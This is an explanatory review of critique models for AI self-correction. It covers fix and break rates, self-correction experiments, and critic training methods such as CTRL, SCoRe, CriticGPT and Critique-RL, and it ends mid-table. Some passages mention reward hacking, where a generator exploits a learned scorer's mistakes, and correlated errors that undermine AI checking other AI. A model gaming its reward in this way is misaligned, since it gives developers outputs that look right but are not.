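# Critique models for AI self-correction: use at deployment and use in training

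## What a critique model does and where it can be used

A critique model, or critic, is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer, then writes what is wrong with the answer so that it can be corrected. Developers use critics on mathematics, program code, summaries and conversation. Some run the critic alongside a finished model, and others use it during a model's training.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a model must find how many positive integers x satisfy x² + 4x + 4 < 20. The answering model rewrote the condition as (x + 2)² < 16 and answered 5. The critique model checked the solution line by line. It accepted the first line, marked the second as wrong because the right-hand side should still be 20, and added that the correct count is 2. The answering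 model then started again from (x + 2)² < 20, found that only 1 and 2 satisfy it, and answered 2.

The critique in this case was useful but incomplete. A bound of 16 would leave only x = 1, so the answer of 5 must come from another error, which the critic did not mention (Xi and colleagues had trained it on critiques that stop at the first error). The critique also included the right answer, and one example is not enough to tell whether the diagnosis or the answer led to the correction.

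### The critique-revision loop

The generator is the model that answers the task. Papers also call it the actor, policy, proposer or prover. The critic, which may be a separate model or the generator under another prompt, writes a critique of the answer. The generator reads the critique and writes a new answer, called the revision. A judge, which may be a person or a model, decides whether an answer is right, sometimes using the critique. An answer key or a test suite can supply the ground truth without relying on the critic or the judge.

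With G for the generator, C for the critic and x for the task, one round of the loop has three steps:

y = G(x)

c = C(x, y)

y′ = G(x, y, c)

Here y is the first answer, c the critique and y′ the revision. The critique and revision steps can be repeated, with the critic reading the whole exchange so far. Xi and colleagues also define a simpler step, y′ = G(x, y), in which the generator revises y without a critique. This is the comparison to look for in any experiment, since models sometimes improve an answer just by trying again.

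Critique and revision can correct a wrong answer, but they also sometimes spoil a right one. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that they make right, and the break rate, b, is the share of right answers that they make wrong. If the generator is right at first with probability p, then after one round it is right with probability p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the code model Qwen2.5-Coder criticise and revise its own solutions to competitive programming problems. It solved 7.88% of them at the first attempt and 8.36% after revision. The gain was small because revision repaired 2.30% of all solutions but ruined 1.82%. Since few solutions were right at first, these figures correspond to a break rate of about 23% and a fix rate of about 2.5%.

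### How a critique differs from a score

A model can also assess an answer with just a number. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) counts both numbers and written comments as feedback from a critic, but here a critique always consists of words. A model trained to give scores is called a reward model. Scores are convenient because a developer can use them to pick the best of ten answers, and training algorithms can use them directly. But a score of 0.2 for the solution above could equally result from a wrong bound, a counting mistake or a misread question, and the generator would have to guess which.

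*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving under training with right-or-wrong scores. The model had failed all four of its attempts on 29% of its training questions, and the researchers asked it to revise its solutions to those questions. When told only that its solution was incorrect, the model fixed 7.05% of the questions. Giving it the correct final answer as well did not help, and it fixed 6.88%. With a step-by-step critique written by a model, it fixed 55.37%, even though only about 60% of those critiques were valid. A step-by-step critique may include parts of the solution as well as a diagnosis, so the gap does not measure the effect of diagnosis alone.

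The same paper explains why in terms of search. Suppose a solution has L steps and the generator must choose each from S options. If it learns only whether the finished solution is right, it may have to try on the order of S^L sequences, because every wrong sequence gets the same feedback. If the critique points to the first wrong step, the generator can settle the steps one at a time, which takes on the order of S × L tries. If the critique also supplies the right step, L tries are enough. For ten steps with five options each, these figures are 9,765,625, 50 and 10. The argument shows where the advantage would come from, but it assumes a critic that is always right and a fixed set of options for each step, and real critics and proofs don't meet these assumptions.

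Even accurate feedback may need someone to put it into words. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder the raw output of failed tests, its success rate rose from 7.88% to 8.97%. When the model first turned the test output into a critique and then revised, the rate reached 11.76%. The tests supplied the same facts both times. (The second procedure does cost an extra pass through the model.)

### At deployment or in training

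*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when the feedback takes effect. A comment such as "Step 3 has an error" can redirect a single answer without changing the model. If the same comment is used as training material, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affects every later answer.

In deployment-time use, the critic checks the outputs of a finished model and no weights change, so this works even with a model whose weights the developer cannot modify. Every answer then takes three model calls instead of one. One large example is OpenAI's code reviewer, which by October 2025 was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Code authors do the revising,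 often with an AI model's help, and they changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

A critic at deployment need not be as capable as the generator. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) paired a 14-billion-parameter generator with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. They sampled sixteen answers per question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. Critique and revision raised the share solved from 83.84% to 90.40% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 77.82% to 90.76% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The two gains probably have different causes. Jin and colleagues also tried deliberately bad critiques, choosing where possible ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With those, the science score fell to 83.33%, but the instruction score was still 87.99%. Most of the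 improvement in following instructions therefore seems to come from making a second attempt, whatever the critique says.

During training, developers use critiques to produce the examples or scores that the generator learns from. They pay for these critiques once, and users then get each answer from a single call. If training costs K and critiquing and revising each answer costs k, training becomes cheaper after K/k answers, provided that both methods improve the answers equally.

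Training a model with critiques does not always improve its performance without them. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. In one run, the model attempted a puzzle, read a critique from a much larger model, tried again, and was rewarded for both attempts. When tested without the critic, it solved 35% of the puzzles, compared with 37% for a model trained without critiques. The first model had learned to use critiques, but the test provided none. When Song and colleagues instead trained the model to produce the revised answers from the question alone, it solved 80%.

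The two uses also need different critics. According to Trębacz and colleagues, an automatic check in training can accept lower precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) in exchange for higher recall (the share of real flaws that it reports), but programmers soon ignore a deployed reviewer that raises false alarms. The researchers therefore train the reviewer as a separate task and advise against using one checker for both jobs.

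### How critiques change a model's weights

The simplest way to use a critic in training is fine-tuning on examples. A developer collects tasks paired with good answers and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. A critic helps produce good answers. The generator answers a task, then uses the critique to revise its answer. The developer then trains the generator on the task and the revision, often leaving out the first answer and the critique.

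Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own outputs. Each output is scored, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In GRPO, a common variant, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer's score is compared with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. When this happens, Zhang and colleagues use critiques to guide revisions and add some of these revisions to the group, so that it may include a correct solution.

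When a model supplies the scores, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Typically, one model compares two answers against a written principle and picks the better one, and a second model learns from many such choices how to score any answer. The generator receives only the score, not the reasoning behind the choices.

Any learned scorer makes mistakes, and a generator in training can learn to exploit them to raise its score instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code generator may drift into overly cautious or stylised output because the check used in training happens to favour it. A critic's mistake at deployment damages the answer being checked, but when the same mistake is repeated over thousands of training examples, the generator can learn to produce the kind of output it rewards.

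Distillation trains a model to produce unaided what it, or another model, produced with help. Jin and colleagues use the current generator with the critique in its input as the teacher, and the same generator without the critique as the student. They train the student to bring its word-by-word predictions closer to the teacher's. They keep a critique only if it is relevant and the revision that follows it is correct, so their training still depends on a correctness check that the weak critic could not provide.

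How much a critique adds to distillation depends on what it is compared with. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small student model rewrites part of its own solution, given a critique and the reference answer. Removing only the critique lowered the average score on six benchmarks by 5.90 points, while removing only the answer lowered it by 0.85. Replacing both with a generic remark lowered it by only 1.46, far less than showing the answer alone, probably because a student that sees only the answer learns to state results without deriving them. By this measure, the specific content of the feedback added about 1.5 points, and scores vary by about 0.5 points between random seeds.

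### Origins

In June 2022, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* announced models trained to point out errors in summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes them in full. That December, in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, trained it on the rewrites, and introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). During 2023, many researchers skipped the training and prompted a finished model to criticise and refine its own work, and Pan and colleagues classified dozens of correction methods. Doubts about whether a model can find its own mistakes then led researchers back to training critics. In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train critics of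 program code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and Xi and colleagues trained theirs on 76,321 critiques of mathematical solutions. In 2025, Xie and colleagues trained a critic by rewarding it when the generator's revision succeeded.

When a critic already works at deployment, the choice between running it there and training with it depends on what training would add. The only gain might be answers that take less compute. The generator might also learn to solve tasks on which critique and revision used to fail, or it might learn the critic's mistakes.

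## Deciding whether a critic can help

Whether a critic raises or lowers a generator's accuracy depends on the generator's starting accuracy, the fix rate and the break rate. A developer can use a few hundred questions with known answers to estimate all three before building anything.

### The accounting rule

Write A for the generator's starting accuracy and A′ for its accuracy after revision. Since A′ = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)f, as given earlier, the change is

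A′ − A = (1 − A)f − Ab

Critique helps only if (1 − A)f exceeds Ab, or equivalently, if the accuracy A is below f/(f + b), the break-even accuracy for rates f and b.

Suppose a critic fixes 30% of wrong answers (its fix rate) and breaks 10% of right ones (its break rate). A generator that gets 50 of 100 questions right gains 15 right answers and loses 5, so it ends at 60. A generator that gets 90 right gains 3 and loses 9, so it ends at 84. The break-even accuracy for this critic is 75%. In practice the two rates would differ between the generators, since the ten answers that the stronger generator gets wrong are probably the hardest to fix.

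Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their own answers without outside help on yes/no reading questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and causal inference (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and Llama-3.1-70B on reading each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, even though it spoiled 19.1% of its right answers. The 70B model spoiled only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because it started at 89.3% and had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

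That starting figure of 17.4% is suspiciously low. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% on the same benchmark for a slightly older Llama model of the same size. Many of the errors that revision fixed may have been caused by a poor set-up for the first answer.

A developer can also have the model revise only some of its answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise a model's first answer, based on signals such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision eliminated the entire gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the test questions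 were kept out of tuning.

### Why a model checking itself often gained nothing

A model that reviews its own answer uses the same question and weights that produced it. Suppose, in the simplest case, that its objections are unrelated to whether the answer is right. It objects to a share r of its answers and replaces each with a new one that is right with probability q. It then fixes a share f = rq of its wrong answers and breaks a share b = r(1 − q) of its right ones, so accuracy changes by r(q − A), where A is the accuracy before review. If new answers are as likely to be right as the old ones, q equals A and accuracy stays the same, however many answers the model replaces.

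A critic can improve a model's answers only if it objects to wrong answers more often than right ones, or if the model's second attempts are better than its first. It can tell wrong answers from right ones without new evidence if checking is easier than solving. For example, a completed Sudoku takes far less work to check than to fill in. But for many questions, checking requires the same knowledge as answering, and a model that lacked that knowledge when it answered still lacks it when it checks.

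In 2023, papers on two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced those gains to the use of the answer key. The experimenters had compared each answer with the key and stopped revising once it was right. No right answer could be spoiled, so the break rate was zero and the change in accuracy was (1 − A)f, which cannot be negative.

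Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, then answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets of 1,319 mathematics questions and 1,221 multiple-choice common-sense questions, and GPT-4 on 200 of each. They also tested both models on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

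| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, key decides when to stop | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Some of these figures rest on very few questions. GPT-4 got only 9 of its 200 mathematics questions wrong, and its gain with the key came from correcting four of them. The key also makes multiple-choice questions easier, because a model that has to try again can rule out the option it chose before.

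Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the mathematics questions, and when it did change an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The collapse on common-sense questions probably happened because many of the wrong options look relevant, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another choice. Rewording the request did not help. Across three different wordings, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on mathematics fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% after two rounds, and Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

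Huang and colleagues found two more ways in which a study can overstate the benefit of self-correction. First, the study can use a weak initial prompt. On a task of writing text that includes specified words, an earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the initial prompt stated the full requirements, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered its score to 75.1. Second, the study can fail to account for the extra computation. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that criticised one another reached 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

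In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended this criticism to the literature up to May 2024. They argue that a fair test must start from the best first answer that the same resources allow. It is therefore fair to use a code interpreter only for correction, because a program has to exist before anyone can run it, but unfair to use web search that way, because the model could have searched before answering. They also count the revisions in Constitutional AI as an unfair test of self-correction, because the first prompt had not told the model to avoid harmful content.

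By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model improving its own answers through prompting alone on general tasks. Correction worked when models had reliable outside feedback or had been fine-tuned, often on more than 100,000 examples. It also worked on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately. Models generally revised well when they had good feedback but had difficulty producing it.

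### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train self-correction, which prompting had failed to produce. Their starting model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved 52.6% of 500 mathematics problems at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after it was told to correct any errors. Revision corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of all problems and made a correct answer wrong on 15.8%, so the fix rate was about 10% and the break rate 30%.

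Fine-tuning on the model's own successful corrections made little difference, and accuracy still fell from 55.4% to 41.2%. Kumar and colleagues also trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, which gave a gain of 1.8 points. When they added examples in which a right answer stays unchanged, the model stopped turning wrong answers into right ones or right answers into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. The examples contained the old model's mistakes, which differ from those of the model in training, and a model can do equally well on the training questions by giving its best answer first and then leaving it alone.

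Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages so that leaving the answer alone stops being the easy solution. In the first stage the model earns reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can then raise its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

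Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α when a wrong answer becomes right, −α when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 when neither happens.

The trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Its fix rate was 14.5% and its break rate 2.3%, so it had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. With the same fix rate but the old break rate of 30%, accuracy would have fallen by about 12 points.

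The advantage over ordinary training is smaller. Reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% at the first attempt, and SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher after its second call. The second call compared better when many samples were available. With 32 samples per problem, majority voting over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while using half the samples for revisions gained 10.5. SCoRe needs an answer key only during training. It involves no written critique, since the model just rewrites its solution.

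### What reasoning models changed

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working, much of it checking, before they answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When the newer models then judged their own finished answers in a separate step, the gain was close to zero. The errors that a model can easily catch are already gone from its first answer, which both raises A and lowers f. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) explains the marginal gains of DeepSeek-V3 in the same way.

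More recent measurements are more favourable to self-correction. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models or model series and found that self-correction improved the average result across models on every benchmark. They report repaired and spoiled answers as shares of all questions, and the rates below are calculated from those shares. SAT here is the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions. All figures are in per cent.

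| Model and task | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open answers | 35.3 | 47.0 | 22 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

The break rate is close to zero on SAT, where a model can substitute its values into the formula and check whether they satisfy it. On expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro still spoiled more than a quarter of its right answers, and it gained slightly overall only because it had so many wrong answers to fix. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain was larger on tasks that other models had rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same computation to generate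 extra independent answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection on that point still applies.

The 2023 finding that self-review generally lowers accuracy no longer holds, though self-review remains weak on open-ended work. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from eleven fields, including law and the humanities, and marked the answers against checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3% and gained only 1.8 points over five rounds of unaided revision, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the prompt listed the checklist items that an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Those items come from the marking scheme, so this result is roughly what a perfect critic could achieve.

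### Telling right from wrong, and saying what to change

To repair an answer, a critic has to notice that it is wrong and then write something that leads the generator to a right one. If the critic notices a share d of the wrong answers, and revision succeeds for a share g of those, the fix rate is f = dg. The break rate depends on false alarms, and on how readily the generator gives in to them. (In debate a critic must also convince a judge, who may be less capable than the critic.)

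Yang and colleagues split self-correction in a related way. Their "confidence level" is the probability that a right answer stays right, or 1 − b, and their "critique score" is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, or f. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B had a confidence level of 91.7% and a critique score of 44.9%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept more of its right answers (96.8%) but corrected only 23.9% of its wrong ones. Because it started at 93.6% accuracy, it had few wrong answers to correct, and its accuracy fell to 92.1%.

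Prompts mostly trade a model's ability to correct wrong answers against its ability to keep right ones. Yang and colleagues found that different prompts made Llama3-8B more or less willing to change its answers without making it much better at knowing when to. When asked the same question again, the model corrected 29.3% of its wrong answers and spoiled 9.1% of its right ones, averaged over three benchmarks. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these figures to 14.6% and 3.8%, and a prompt that urged the model to find errors raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%.

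Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on yes/no questions using only examples in which the first answer was wrong. The model then fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but also changed 98.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had learned to reverse nearly every answer. A high fix rate is therefore not evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. When they added examples of right answers that should stay unchanged, the model fixed 57.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 16.3% of its right ones, and revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%.

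A model can also repair answers without diagnosing them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports a test of a Claude model on 148 of its own wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The model recognised only 15 as wrong, but corrected 43 when it tried without a hint. It corrected only 19 when given a hint about where the error was, so without the hint it was probably solving the problems afresh. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, recognising 17 of 30 errors and repairing 5. The test used only wrong solutions, so it doesn't measure how often the models break correct answers, and 30 errors are too few for a firm comparison.

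A developer can use this difference to choose what to buy or build. If the generator revises well but nobody can tell it which answers are wrong, a better detector will help, even if it gives little explanation. If errors are easy to spot but the revisions still fail, the critic has to give more specific advice.

### Choosing the critic

The easiest critic to set up is the generator itself under another prompt, but how well it works depends on how the prompt presents the answer. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response. On average, fourteen non-reasoning models corrected the errors in their own response 64.5% less often than those in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models were already capable of the correction. They did much worse on errors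 that weren't planted. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as coming from a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh prompt is worth trying because it takes little effort, but the model will still miss most of the errors it missed when it wrote the answer.

A second model from the same family is easy to add, but one from a different family may be a better checker. Lu and colleagues tested self-checking, checking within a family and checking across families, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. They assumed that the generator keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one, and measured the benefit as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the generator's own accuracy. Self-checking brought the least benefit, checking within a family somewhat more, and checking across families the most. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution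 the more it resembled what they would have written. Reasoning training made the Qwen models more lenient towards their own wrong answers and better at judging those of other families. The checkers gave only verdicts, so the experiment did not test which models give the best advice.

Models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and between more accurate models even when they had no known connection. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any relationship between the models.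 *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. A stronger critic may thus make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be errors the generator also makes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much such overlap matters. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

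p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims get past both models. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%, even if ρ stays at 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. These results look less favourable to mixing families than Lu and colleagues' result, possibly because the tasks differed. Lu and colleagues had models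 judge full solutions, where familiar reasoning can sway the verdict, while Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims. If two critics are equally accurate on the task, the one from a different family is the better choice, but a different family is probably not worth a loss of accuracy. A developer can also train a separate critic for one kind of task, as Xi and colleagues did for mathematics.

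An outside check, such as a test suite, a code interpreter or a proof checker, avoids most of this problem because its result does not come from a language model. It can also select which answers to revise at deployment, as the answer key did in the early experiments. The developer runs the tests first and sends only the failures for revision, so revision cannot spoil an answer that passed. Kamoi and colleagues found broad agreement in the literature that correction works under these conditions.

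Tests and proof checkers catch only the errors they cover. A wrong program that passes an incomplete test suite won't be revised, and a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement matches the original question. Tests also give little guidance on what to change. Xie and colleagues' model revised better when it first turned the test output into a critique, which suggests using tests to decide whether to revise and a critic to work out what to change.

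## Training a critic and the model that responds to it

To train a critic, a developer needs a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, but there is rarely a reference critique to compare against. In 2024, OpenAI addressed this by planting errors in the work being critiqued, so that raters knew what a good critique should mention. Later methods check whether the critique led to a correct revision. This check is easy to run where tests or reference answers exist, but a critic can sometimes pass it without identifying an error.

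### Planted errors: CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a programming question and an answer, quotes the passages it objects to, and comments on each. They built it in five steps:

1. Contractors edited subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. They ran an existing critic on the altered code three times, aiming for bugs that it missed at least once.
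3. The same contractors compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or raised false or trivial ones, and how helpful it was overall.
4. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning made the critic more likely to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

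Planting the bug makes the rating in step 3 easier, because a rater who doesn't know what is wrong with a program cannot easily tell what a critique has missed. Raters agreed with each other less often on unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code performed much worse.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors and in more than 80% on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the model did. CriticGPT's lead was smaller on natural errors, possibly because its training data consisted mostly of planted bugs and because a person had already noticed each natural error in the test, which favored the human reviewers.

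CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by sampling 28 times for each program and choosing the critique with the highest value of

s + λn

where s is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages that the critique quotes, and λ sets how strongly the search favours longer critiques. They did not know which setting would be best for producing training data.

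The researchers also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, and they contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by deleting bad comments.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged.

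McAleese and colleagues did not test whether CriticGPT's critiques lead to better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the generator's training data, and noted that a critic might also introduce consistent biases of its own.

### Rewarding the revision: CTRL

Xie and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a test suite. In their method, CTRL, a critique earns a reward of 1 if the generator's revision passes every test, and 0 otherwise. In the notation of the critique-revision loop, the objective is to maximise

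J(θ) = E[R(y′)], where c ~ C_θ(x, y) and y′ ~ G(x, y, c)

Here θ is the critic's weights, R(y′) is the reward, and E is the average over problems, first solutions, critiques and revisions. Training changes only θ, and the generator G stays fixed.

Most critiques of solutions to a hard problem do not lead to a correct revision, so Xie and colleagues first gave the critic a better starting point. They had the base model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, write critiques using a hint based on the solution's test results. If the solution had passed, the hint was to praise it briefly. If it had failed completely, the hint was to start again, and if it had failed in part, the hint included the error message and the failing test. They then fine-tuned the model to write the same critiques without seeing the hints.

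Reinforcement learning followed, on 18,820 programming problems. The critic wrote a group of critiques of the same solution, and the generator revised the solution once for each. Critique i then received the advantage

Aᵢ = (R(y′ᵢ) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is GRPO applied to critiques, so those that beat their group's average become more likely.

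The table shows results on competitive programming problems (CodeContests) after one revision, as percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuned, then RL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning fixed more wrong solutions but also broke more correct ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points, about two-thirds of which came from breaking fewer correct solutions. The break rate fell from about 38% to 11%.

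Although training used only single revisions, the critic continued to help over several rounds, and the share of problems solved reached 16.24% after five. It also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator that it had not trained with, raising its score from 20.61% to 25.45% over five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, however, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic, solving 35.36% after one round compared with 33.39% with the trained one. Qwen2.5-Coder's programs also timed out more often on LiveCodeBench after revision, in 16.61% of cases compared with 10.54% before.

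### Rewarding the verdict as well: Critique-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding a critic based on the revised answers improves its suggestions but leaves it poor at judging whether an answer is right. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on school mathematics with three versions of this reward. One rewarded a correct revision, and another rewarded the change in correctness between the original answer and the revision. These two are nearly equivalent, because the original answer's score is already fixed when the critic starts writing. Both made the critic too cautious, so it turned fewer right answers wrong but helped correct few additional wrong ones. The third version gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. That critic helped correct more answers but did not learn to stop turning right ones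 wrong. Under all three rewards, the critic became better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

Revision reward depends on what the generator does, so a critic can misjudge an answer without losing reward. It can approve a wrong answer and still earn the reward if the generator happens to fix it. It can also reject a correct answer and lose nothing if the generator ignores the critique.

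Critique-RL therefore trains the judgement first. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it doesn't, and the generator revises nothing. In the second stage, the objective is

r_rev + β₁r_ver − β₂KL

where r_rev is 1 for a correct revision and r_ver is 1 for a correct verdict. KL measures how far the critic has moved from the one that the first stage produced, and subtracting it discourages the critic from losing the judgement it has learned. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each term.

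The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter generator with a critic of the same size, on competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and algebra word problems (AQuA). Each cell shows the percentage accuracy of the revised answers, with that of the critic's verdicts in brackets.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.74 | 75.66 | 63.39 |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.84 (67.59) | 78.77 (79.42) | 59.45 (68.67) |
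| Revision reward only (CTRL) | 53.86 (71.42) | 81.35 (83.44) | 64.96 (71.66) |
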